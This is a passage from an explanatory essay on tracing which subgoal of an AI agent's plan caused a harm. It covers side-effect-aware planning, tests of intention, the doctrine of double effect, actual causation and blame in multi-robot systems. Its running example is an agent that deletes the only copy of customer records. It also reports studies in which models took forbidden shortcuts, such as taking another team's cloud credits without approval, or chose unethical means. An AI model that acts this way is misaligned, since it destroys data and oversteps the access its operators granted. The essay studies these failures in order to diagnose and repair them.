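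For policy side effects, the planner ticks off the other agents' plans instead. The translation works backwards through each plan, much as Pollock's planner does from a goal, to find sets of conditions under which the plan's last few steps would still succeed. If one of these sets holds when the truck has finished, the planner can tick off that plan without penalty.

Goal side effects take the most work because the planner has to, in effect, plan for the animals as well as the truck. Once the truck reaches the factory, the planner saves a copy of the situation and tries to achieve the beaver's first goal using the beaver's own actions. It then restores the copy and tries the next goal, incurring a penalty for each goal it gives up on.

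The costs can vary with how likely each agent is to pursue a goal next, or with how much it matters to keep the goal achievable even if nobody is expected to pursue it.

The results for the wildlife problem were:

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Animals' plans blocked | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard planning) | 17 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 s |
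| Facts changed | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 s |
| Plans blocked | not given | 1 of 3 | not given | 6.5 s |
| Goals blocked | not given | not given | 1 of 3 | 38.0 s |

Changing fewer facts did not help the animals. In another problem it made things worse, because the planner cut the number of changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. Counting changes gives every fact equal weight, so a plan can score well by leaving trivial things alone. This is a good reason not to measure an agent's side effects by how much of the world it changed.

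The experiments covered twelve small problems in four domains, and Klassen and colleagues caution that the number of side effects depends heavily on the domain. Standard planning took about half a second in every case, and avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long. Tripling the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant ones raised the time for finding the plan with the fewest changed facts from 7 seconds to more than 160, not counting about 50 seconds for the translation.

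For tracing, a simpler version of the translation would be enough. An investigator could assign a penalty to a single harm, such as the loss of the customer records, and no penalty to anything else. If the plan with the lowest penalty for a subgoal has a penalty of zero, the agent could have achieved that subgoal without that harm. Otherwise, the harm is unavoidable. Repeating this test for each node from the deletion up to the report would identify the responsible subgoal, as long as the planner also has to meet the conditions that each node inherits. Without those conditions, its plan might free 50 GB by erasing the sales data.

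Goal side effects also help an investigator find harms that nobody listed in advance, which HACKER and CHEF would have missed. The investigator can ask what other people were able to do before the agent acted and can't do now. For example, an account manager could have looked up a customer's past orders before midnight but not by morning. The investigator still needs some list of people and what they might want, but it's easier to think of "look up an order" than of every file someone might need to do it.

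Klassen and colleagues list further limits. Their method covers only the next goal someone pursues after the plan ends, so it leaves out agents acting at the same time, such as a colleague who needed the archive at 3 a.m. It can't detect a broken vase if the model doesn't represent whether the vase is broken. Preserving the listed goals may also hinder unlisted ones.

### How hard it is to be sure

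Determining whether a subgoal has a harmless plan is itself a planning problem, in which the goal also requires that the harm be absent. Olz and colleagues use this approach to test whether an effect is guaranteed. They add a fact that is true exactly when the effect is absent, then check whether any plan makes that fact true. If no plan does, the effect is guaranteed.

That makes tracing as hard as planning in the worst case. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, though the time may grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. A world with 30 true-or-false facts has more than a billion possible states, and a plan may have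 to pass through a large share of them.

With a library of methods, the difficulty depends on how the methods refer to one another. Olz and colleagues summarise the known results for deciding whether a plan exists:

| Kind of hierarchical problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order, and no subgoal contains itself | PSPACE-complete |
| Steps in a fixed order, and subgoals may contain themselves in any way | EXPTIME-complete |
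| No restrictions | Undecidable |

Any program that solves an EXPTIME-complete problem needs exponential time in the worst case. For an undecidable problem, no program can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Methods can make planning undecidable because a subgoal may contain itself, so the planner can keep breaking it down forever without determining whether a plan exists. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) also considers whether a hierarchical plan can reach a specified state, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know, and describes that problem as intractable too.

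The rover algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the library grows. It achieves this by requiring a library in which no subgoal contains itself, and by not checking whether the methods it combines could be carried out one after another. Skipping that check is why it got the Friday plan wrong. Olz and colleagues also reach polynomial time by not requiring that the steps can be executed, but their version allows subgoals that contain themselves.

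These results describe the worst case, and the planners in the wildlife experiment finished in under a minute. Still, the results mean that an investigator may have to stop before the search is complete. If the search has already found a harmless plan, the subgoal is cleared, and anyone can check the plan by going through its steps. Otherwise, the harm may be unavoidable, or the search may have been too short.

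## A burnt garage: testing whether a harm was a means or a side effect

Searching for harmless alternatives can take a long time, so it helps to find out first whether the plan needed the harm. An agent that needs a harm will look for another way to cause it if the first way fails. If the harm was only a side effect, the agent has no reason to cause it again, and changing one step may be enough to prevent it.

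If someone has recorded the causal links in an agent's goal tree, those links show whether a harm was a means or a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that also works for agents whose plans nobody has written down. In the paper's first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does.

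### Would Bob still have lit the fire?

Ward and colleagues represent the case with a structural causal influence model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It shows the agent's decision, the outcomes that depend on it, and the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the results are from the agent's point of view.

```
Bob lights the fire ──→ Insurer pays ──→ Bob's utility
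        │
        └──→ Alice's car burns
```

Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

Suppose the insurer would pay £50,000, the garage is worth £20,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about Alice's car. Burning the garage gains him £30,000, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would gain £50,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he wouldn't burn it. This shows that he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing and he would still burn it, so he didn't intend to destroy her car.

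The diagram gives part of this answer without any numbers. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the outcome and on to the agent's utility. No arrow leaves Alice's car, so Bob cannot have intended what happened to it. If Bob had a grudge against Alice, the diagram would have an arrow from her car to his utility, and the answer would depend on the payoffs.

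Suppose seeing the car burn is worth £10,000 to him. The fire is then worth £40,000 in total, and a guaranteed payout of £50,000 would be enough to keep him at home, so the loss of the car is a side effect even though he welcomes it. Now suppose seeing the car burn is worth £40,000 to him, which makes the fire worth £70,000. Neither a guaranteed payout nor the certain loss of the car would keep him at home on its own, but the two together are worth £90,000 and would keep him there, so he intended both.

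In symbols, let π be what the agent did, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. E[U] is the agent's expected utility. Requiring the smallest set keeps out the car when the payout alone is enough.

Bob can't collect the money unless the garage burns down, so "garage burns down" belongs in the diagram between the fire and the insurer. If lightning were about to burn it down, Bob could do nothing and still end up £30,000 better off, the same as if he had lit the fire. He therefore intended to destroy the garage, even though he doesn't want to lose it and losing it costs him £20,000.

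| What would happen anyway | Bob lights the fire | Bob stays in bed | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £30,000 | £0 | |
| Insurer pays | £30,000 | £50,000 | yes |
| Alice's car burns | £30,000 | £0 | no |
| Garage burns down | £30,000 | £30,000 | yes |

The test depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example in which a man called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he doesn't intend to kill either of them by running over the pedestrian.

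### Moving Alice's car

Whether the harm was a means affects which fixes will work. In the original story, Alice could have saved her car by parking it down the street, and Bob could have saved it by waiting until she had driven to work. If he could have waited, the responsible subgoal is the lowest step in his goal tree, lighting the fire while her car was there.

Now suppose the insurer is suspicious of fires that damage only the owner's property, and will pay only if a neighbour claims too. Bob still doesn't care about the car, but he needs it to burn so that Alice will make a claim. He could do nothing and collect his £30,000 if the car and the garage were both certain to burn, but not if only one of them was, so destroying the car is now a means to the payout.

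```
Collect the insurance money
├── Burn down the garage
└── Get Alice to make a claim
    └── Destroy Alice's car   (Alice loses her car)
```

Parking down the street would no longer protect Alice, because Bob would go and find her car. An investigator can start with the subgoal the harm serves, "get Alice to make a claim". If scorching her fence would also have produced a claim, the responsible subgoal is "destroy Alice's car". If the insurer would have paid only after a claim for a car, Bob couldn't have collected the money without the harm, so the top goal is responsible.

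### Inferring an intention from behaviour

An investigator can rarely look up an agent's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the test. The investigator fixes the outcome, and if the agent changes what it does, it intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the best policy however someone changes its surroundings, and if it gives up its original policy when the alternative is just as good. Bob might not meet the second condition. If lightning is about to burn the garage, he gains nothing by lighting the fire, but he might do it anyway because he has already bought the petrol. An observer would then wrongly conclude that he never meant to burn the garage down.

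In 2024, they applied the behavioural version to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, which suggests it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, because nobody had checked every combination of outcomes.

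They also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an emergency number. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and that the user would say "monkey" first. It steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", so getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

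A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4. But the added sentence may have changed more than the outcome. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned it, as Louis hadn't recognised his uncle, or perhaps the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

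The same problem would arise if someone reran the midnight agent with a note that the customer records were already gone. The agent might stop to ask what had happened, and under the test, stopping would count as evidence that it had meant to destroy the records. Changing the archive's contents and leaving the instructions alone would be safer.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice questions for several families of models. The largest models scored nearly perfectly for intending helpful outcomes. Other questions covered unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a superior whose job the user wants. A model counted as intending the rumours if it chose them only when the superior's job was the only suitable one. One Llama chat model had the lowest score, but it typically chose the unethical option whether or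 not it was needed, so a low score on this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

More recent results cast doubt on the assumption that language models are robustly optimal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a simulated grid always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but a key also influenced its route when there was no door. If an agent reacts to useless objects, a change in its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

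In a related study, *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested when ten newer models would take a forbidden shortcut to finish a task. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. Across seven tasks, the models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. With the official route blocked, the agent can't finish the task without the shortcut, so by our definition the task itself is responsible for any harm the shortcut does. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't infer a motive from the shortcut alone, so their rates don't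 measure intention in Ward's sense.

### Bratman's two bombers

Michael Bratman uses a more detailed version of the terror bomber and the tactical bomber to show what an intention does. Both of his bombers want to win the war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrify the enemy population. Strategic Bomber, his name for the tactical bomber, plans to bomb a munitions plant next to the school.

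```
TERROR BOMBER
Win the war
└── Terrify the population
    └── Kill the children
        └── Bomb the school   (children die)

STRATEGIC BOMBER
Win the war
└── Destroy the munitions plant
    └── Bomb the plant   (children die)
```

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, which might mean finding out when they are in class. He also has to avoid anything that would save them. If a troop movement he was considering would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he would have a reason to cancel it. Strategic Bomber would have no such reason, because his plan would work just as well with the school empty. The garage test gives the same result. If the children were going to die anyway and their deaths would terrify the population just as much, Terror Bomber could stay at home, but Strategic Bomber would still have to bomb the plant.

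The doctrine of double effect, which can permit Strategic Bomber's raid but not Terror Bomber's, comes in several versions. In the one that Lindner and colleagues use, an action must meet five conditions:

- The action is good or neutral in itself.
- The agent intends something good.
- The agent intends nothing bad.
- No bad effect is a means to the goal.
- The good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

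### Teaching the doctrine to a computer

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses conditions like these in a formal logic and checks them with a theorem prover. It tests two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Switching meets all the conditions checked, while pushing fails only the one about means.

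To decide whether a harm is a means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete everything in the description that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then check whether the good effect still follows. In the trolley problem, switching tracks still saves the two people when the person on the side track is deleted, so the harm to that person is a side effect. If the person to be pushed is deleted instead, the trolley hits the two, so the harm to that person is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the method gives odd results when the harm and the good effect involve the same objects.

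They also argue that a checker needs access to the agent's intentions, because payoffs and actions are not enough. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One was avoiding the person, but the other has learned to like killing dogs. Only the first car complies with the doctrine. The garage test could help tell them apart, because the second car would still try to hit the dog if there were no person on the road.

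They sketch a simpler rule for planners. A fact counts as a means to an effect if one action in the plan requires the fact and a later action produces the effect. This rule is too broad. If a robot makes tea and then waters a plant, hot water counts as a means to the watered plant, because making tea requires hot water and comes first.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019; journal version 2020) gives a definition that handles whole plans better. A fact is a means to a goal if deleting that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave the goal unachieved. If an action can no longer run after the deletion, the checker skips it and continues with the rest of the plan.

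In their trolley problem, a trolley threatens five people. Keeping them alive is the goal and is worth 5, while one man's death is worth −1. In one version, the agent can pull a lever that sends the trolley towards the one man. In the footbridge version, the agent pushes a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. They give pushing itself a value of −1, because they assume it is bad whatever its effects.

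| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | met | not met |
| Some part of the goal is good | met | met |
| No part of the goal is bad | met | met |
| No harm is a means | met | not met |
| The final state is good overall | met (5 − 1 = 4) | met (5 − 1 = 4) |
| Verdict | permissible | impermissible |

In the lever case, the checker deletes the one man's death, and the five still survive. In the push case, it deletes "dead on the track" from the effects of pushing. The man then stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so the goal fails.

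The checker may have to try deleting a fact from many combinations of actions. Suppose a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object in a dark room. If the checker deletes the light from only one of these actions, the person can still see the object, so it has to delete the light from both to find that light was a means. Deleting every occurrence doesn't always work, though. If the plan presses a switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp as it was, while removing one changes it.

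If a fact occurs as an effect 30 times in a plan, there are more than a billion combinations of deletions to try. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against the doctrine is co-NP-complete. One combination that makes the goal fail is enough to show that the plan violates the doctrine by using a harm as a means, and anyone can check that combination quickly, but nobody knows a fast general way to show that a plan passes.

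| Principle | What the checker looks at | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Each action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| The plan causes no harm | Combinations of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| No harm is a means | Combinations of the plan's effects | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | All five conditions | co-NP-complete |
| No reachable outcome is better | Every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |
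| No other plan avoids the harm | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |

Searching for harmless alternatives is most like the last row, which Lindner and colleagues call the Asimovian principle after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Under their principle, the alternative doesn't have to achieve the original goal, so the midnight agent could satisfy it by doing nothing all night. To test whether a subgoal was responsible, the checker would have to require the alternative to achieve that subgoal. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones, which is another reason to check first whether the harm was a means.

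An agent can pass the double-effect check even when it had a harmless alternative. Suppose the midnight agent could have compressed the log files but deleted the archive instead. The deletion was not bad in itself, the report was a good goal, and losing the records was not a means to it. If someone values the report more than the records, the plan passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list a further condition, that the agent would rather not do the action and can't avoid it. This would rule out the deletion, but they leave it out of their formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

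### The closeness problem

Terror Bomber could object that he doesn't need the children to die. As the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out, he only needs people to believe they are dead until the war is over. If his intention is described this narrowly, their deaths are a side effect, and we can no longer use the doctrine to condemn him for intending them. The closeness problem is that an agent can nearly always describe what it intends so narrowly that the harm is left out.

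Warren Quinn replied that we should instead ask whether the agent's plan requires the victims to be involved in something that will harm them. Terror Bomber needs the children to be in the school when the bomb falls, even if he doesn't strictly need them to die. Strategic Bomber's plan doesn't require the children to be involved at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's method has a similar effect, because it deletes the person and not just the death.

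The other two formal tests depend on how someone describes the world. In the footbridge model, "dead on the track" is a single fact. If we split it into "on the track" and "dead", we can delete the death and leave the man's body to stop the trolley, so his death is no longer a means. Pushing him would then be impermissible only because Lindner and colleagues assumed that pushing is bad in itself. The result of the garage test similarly depends on whether "children die" and "people believe the children are dead" are separate outcomes of the bombing or one leads to the other.

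The midnight agent raises the same problem. Losing the archive is a means to freeing space if the model contains the single fact "the archive is gone", but losing the records is a side effect if the model separates the file from the records in it. The choice of model doesn't change which subgoal is responsible, because the search for harmless alternatives covers both means and side effects. A wrong label can only make the search start in the wrong place, so the investigator should treat the label as provisional and still check every level.

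### Do intentions matter to what an agent may do?

In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) argues that an agent's intention never in itself makes an action permissible or impermissible. The intention may show what kind of person the agent is, or whether we should blame them. He gives the example of someone who saves a drowning child only to become famous. Most of us would think less of the rescuer, but wouldn't want the child left in the water.

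Markoč rejects the doctrine of double effect, but he also criticizes the best-known arguments against giving intentions any weight, such as the argument that people can't choose their intentions. He argues instead that nobody has produced a good enough argument for giving intentions weight, whether from examples, moral principles or theory. This leaves open the possibility that someone will.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also distinguishes an action's permissibility from its meaning and from blame. According to Wołk, Scanlon is criticizing an absolutist version of the doctrine, in which permissibility depends only on intention. The computer versions also check whether each action is bad in itself and whether the good outweighs the harm, so they are not absolutist in this sense.

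Tracing doesn't depend on who is right. Markoč allows that something can matter indirectly because it indicates future harm, and an investigator uses intentions as that kind of indicator. He could accept that both cars were permitted to hit the dog to avoid the person. But the car whose goals include killing dogs will hit another one even when there is nobody in the road, so it needs a different repair from the other car.

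### What the label "side effect" leaves out

Ashton objects that the label "side effect" reduces blame because it implies that nobody intended the harm. But the law has more categories than intended and unintended. In the scheme Ashton sets out, a person can cause harm purposely, knowingly (they know it is almost certain), recklessly (they foresee that it might happen and go ahead), or negligently (they should have foreseen it).

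Some legal systems count an almost certain side effect as intended, which lawyers call oblique or indirect intent. Ashton's example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths don't help him collect the money, so under the garage test they are a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. But it would be absurd to treat the bomber as if he had killed them by accident. Ward and colleagues say that their test captures only direct intent.

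What the agent knew is worth recording separately from whether the harm was a means. In the original story, Bob destroyed Alice's car knowingly. If he had only thought that the fire might spread, he would have been reckless, and if he hadn't looked to see what was parked nearby, he might have been negligent. The responsible subgoal is the same in all three cases, as long as Bob could have waited for Alice to drive away.

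The repair also depends on what the agent knew. If the midnight agent had read that the archive was the only copy and deleted it anyway, it would need a rule against deleting the only copy of anything without permission. Telling it to check for other copies wouldn't help. If it had never checked, it would need both that rule and an instruction to check.

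## A team plan and warehouse robots: harms with more than one cause

The tests described so far change one part of a plan and check whether the harm would still have happened. They give the wrong answer if the agent did two things that would each have caused the harm alone.

Suppose the midnight agent also has to secure the finished report. It replaces the server's encryption key and deletes the old one, which was the only way to read the customer records in the archive. It deletes the archive and the old key at the same moment.

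```
Finish the sales report by 6 a.m.
├── Produce the sales table
│   └── Free 50 GB of disk space
│       └── Delete the old archive   (customer records lost)
└── Secure the finished report
    └── Replace the encryption key
        └── Delete the old key       (customer records lost)
```

Undoing only one of the deletions would not have kept the data readable, because reading it required both the archive and the key. The counterfactual test therefore rules out both deletions and the subgoals above them as causes. As before, it identifies the top goal, which is probably fine, and misses the parts of the plan that need repair.

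Searching a single path for a harmless alternative doesn't help either. If the agent had compressed log files but still deleted the key, the records would still have been lost. Unless the investigator also changes the other branch, even "produce the sales table" looks impossible to achieve without the harm.

### What makes something an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) made it simpler and stricter. In the paper's first example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it.

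We would defend that answer by pointing out that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. The definition uses the same fact, because it lets us undo a suspected cause while holding other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Undoing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever we hold fixed.

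In symbols, a model M consists of variables and equations for how they depend on one another, and u stands for the background conditions. A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and φ both actually happened.
- There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. This means that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had stayed as it was.
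- No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps out irrelevant extras. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

In the midnight example, undoing only one deletion leaves the records lost, even if other facts are held fixed, but undoing both saves them. The cause is therefore the pair of deletions, and each deletion is part of it.

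Now suppose the agent deleted the archive at 1 a.m. and the key at 3 a.m. Deleting the key locked no records away, because they were already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and undo the first deletion, the records survive. So deleting the archive, like Suzy's throw, is the whole cause of the loss.

The model needs a variable for whether deleting the key locked anything away to give this answer. If it records only which things the agent deleted, the two stories look the same in it. An investigator couldn't distinguish them either from a log without times.

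Halpern thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have proved his own right. His definition is useful here because it finds causes that the plain test misses. But the plain test also finds too many causes, and the definition doesn't fix that. Any single fact that passes the plain test is a cause under all three versions of the definition, so wanting the report still counts as a cause of the loss.

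### Cables under the road

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply the definition to plans that several agents carry out together. They want to know who is responsible when, for example, a highway upgrade misses its deadline and causes traffic problems over a holiday weekend. Their worked example has two tasks:

```
Upgrade the road
├── Lay cables for the traffic signals   (cable contractor)
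└── Surface the road                     (surfacing contractor)
```

They turn the plan into a causal model with two kinds of link. An establishing link is what we have been calling a causal link. A clobbering link marks a task that would undo a condition another task needs. For example, surfacing the road clobbers laying the cables, because the cables have to go under the surface, so the road must be surfaced after the cables are laid.

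Each task has variables for whether it is enabled, whether the assigned agent intends to do it, and whether the agent performs it:

```
performed = enabled AND intended
enabled   = the needed earlier tasks were performed
            AND no clobbering task came in between
```

If there are several ways to meet a task's conditions, any one is enough. The upgrade succeeds if the cables are in place and the road has a surface.

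When a plan fails, Alechina and colleagues look for the missing intentions that caused the failure. "Road surfacing not performed" is also a cause, but they leave it out because they are interested only in the agents' intentions. Leaving it out also avoids counting one lapse twice.

An agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of variables in the cause that belong to the agent, and k is the total number of variables in the cause plus the number we have to hold fixed. If there is more than one possible cause or choice of what to hold fixed, the agent gets the highest value.

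Suppose the cable contractor lays the cables but the surfacing contractor never turns up. The only cause is the surfacing contractor's missing intention, so m = 1 and k = 1, and that contractor's responsibility is 1.

In an extended version of the plan, the surfacing contractor must also do a preparatory task first, which we can think of as digging a trench. In this example, nobody does anything. The cable contractor couldn't have laid cables without a trench, so we don't know whether that contractor intended to lay them.

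| What happened | Did the cable contractor intend to work? | Cable contractor | Surfacing contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables laid, road not surfaced | yes | 0 | 1 |
| No trench, cables or surface | yes | 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| No trench, cables or surface | no | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An agent's degree of blame accounts for this uncertainty by averaging its responsibility over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 50% chance that the cable contractor intended to work, its blame is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, and the surfacing contractor's is 5/6. Alechina and colleagues suggest we may want to presume that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence otherwise. Under that presumption, the cable contractor's blame would be 0.

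This model has a serious gap for side effects. Suppose both contractors intend to do their work, but the surfacing contractor works too early and covers the road before the cables are in. The job fails because a clobbering task came in between, and the equations don't assign that variable to any agent. Both contractors therefore have a responsibility of 0, although one of them ruined the job. Side effects usually come from work that agents intended to do, but the method assigns responsibility for work they didn't intend to do.

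We can adapt it by replacing "the plan failed" with "the records were lost" and looking for actions the agent performed. The table gives the results for pairs of deletions. In the last row, the agent deletes both copies of the records.

| Situation | First deletion | Second deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, both at the same instant | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough, archive first and key later | 1/2 | 0 |
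| The loss requires both | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, deleting the archive is the whole cause but scores only 1/2, because we have to change one variable and hold another fixed. A degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on that one act. It isn't a share of the damage, since the rows add up to 1, 1/2 and 2 rather than always to 1.

### When a computer can find the causes quickly

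To check a proposed cause, a computer must show that some change prevents the outcome and that no smaller change does. In general, this problem is complete for the class Dᵖ, which combines a problem in NP with one in co-NP. Deciding whether a single act is part of any cause is harder, because the computer must also search for the other parts. That problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP.

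Alechina and colleagues prove that two restrictions make these problems easier. A model is monotone if every variable is true or false and no equation uses "not". It is conjunctive if the equations also avoid "or".

| Question | Any model | Monotone | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts a cause? | Dᵖ-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is this fact part of a cause? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
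| Is its responsibility at least 1/k? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |

The outcome must also be monotone or conjunctive. Team plans always give monotone models, but translating them is practical only if each task has few preconditions, because the number of ways to establish a task can double with each added precondition. The model is conjunctive if there is only one way to establish each task's conditions. Most planning algorithms come close to this because they add only one task for each condition, but they don't usually check for redundancy.

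In a monotone model, there is a simple way to find one cause of a loss. We list every variable that is true and imagine switching them all to false, which prevents the loss. We then restore the variables to true one at a time, leaving a variable false only if restoring it would make the loss occur. The variables left false make up a cause. We need this method for the archive and the key because "either deletion is enough" contains an "or" and so isn't conjunctive.

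### Two robots in a narrow corridor

With the archive and the key, either act was enough to do the harm. In other cases, acts that are harmless alone do harm together. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry shelves to a counter. Each robot learns its job without information about the others. When several of them take large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time, human workers can't get through.

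```
ROBOT A                            ROBOT B
Deliver a shelf                    Deliver a shelf
└── Carry it to the counter        └── Carry it to the counter
    └── Take the corridor              └── Take the corridor
              (together: workers can't get through)
```

If two robots are blocking the corridor and there is another route, either robot could have prevented the harm by taking that route. Both choices pass the counterfactual test, but only one robot has to change its route. The fault is in the combination of the two choices, as with the soggy broccoli.

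In their method, the robots first work out the best way to do their own jobs. A central monitor then estimates the penalty for what they do together. An algorithm called RECON splits this penalty into a share for each robot, and the robots plan again with their shares included. The monitor needs information about the harm beforehand, either from its designers or from human feedback.

RECON finds a robot's share by comparing the actual situation with "counterfactual neighbours", which differ from it only in features that the robot controls and that affect the penalty, such as the size of the shelf it carries. A more usual comparison would move the robot elsewhere on the map, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that this gives no information about the effect of several robots carrying large shelves.

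Let R be the actual penalty, R\* the largest possible penalty, and R_min the lowest penalty among the robot's counterfactual neighbours. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each robot gets a score b, which determines its share B:

b = ½ (R\* + R − R_min)

B = R × b / (sum of all the robots' scores)

Suppose three robots are in the corridor. The penalty is 0 for one large shelf, 10 for two and 12 for three. Robots A and B carry large shelves, and C carries nothing.

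| Robot | Penalty if it did otherwise | Score b | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ (12 + 10 − 0) = 11 | 4.07 |
| B | 0 | ½ (12 + 10 − 0) = 11 | 4.07 |
| C | 12 | ½ (12 + 10 − 12) = 5 | 1.85 |

C gets nearly a fifth of the penalty for a blockage it did nothing to cause, because the formula adds R\* to every score to keep scores from being negative. The same term is useful when a harm has more causes than it needs. Once ten robots are blocking a corridor, removing one hardly helps, so a rule based only on the difference each robot makes would assign each of them almost none of the penalty. RECON still divides up the whole penalty, but it barely distinguishes the robots that contributed from those that didn't. For example, if 11 of 12 robots carry large shelves and the penalty is the logarithm of one more than the number of large shelves, the empty robot's share is about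 94% of a loaded robot's.

The robots then plan again with two goals in strict order, doing their jobs first and reducing their own penalties second. A robot's penalty depends only on its own state, such as whether it is carrying a large shelf in a corridor, so the robot learns to avoid taking large shelves through corridors whether or not another robot is there. That makes planning easier but also rules out some harmless trips.

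Changing several robots' routes may create new blockages that the first round of penalties didn't cover, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian also trained versions of RECON to predict penalties in situations the robots hadn't met. One version learned from the robots' shares alone, and the other also learned from the counterfactuals.

They tested the method in three simulated settings: the warehouse, a kitchen where food must stay away from garbage bins, and a seabed where robots carrying chemical samples can damage coral. The baselines included robots that ignored side effects, a "difference reward" that penalizes each robot for the difference it makes, and a "considerate reward" that depends partly on the other robots' penalties.

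With 25 robots, the researchers changed the plans of those with the highest shares first. In the warehouse and seabed settings, most of the benefit came from changing half the robots' plans, while in the kitchen the penalty fell steadily as more plans were changed. The difference reward did no better than ignoring side effects in the warehouse and the kitchen. That comparison may be a little unfair, because the researchers had to adapt the difference reward. Their version compares the actual penalty with a robot's worst alternative instead of its best.

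In tests that changed half the robots and varied the total number, the two trained versions of RECON produced lower penalties than the other methods. Changing every robot cut the penalties by over 60% more. As the number of robots rose from 10 to 100, running time grew roughly in proportion.

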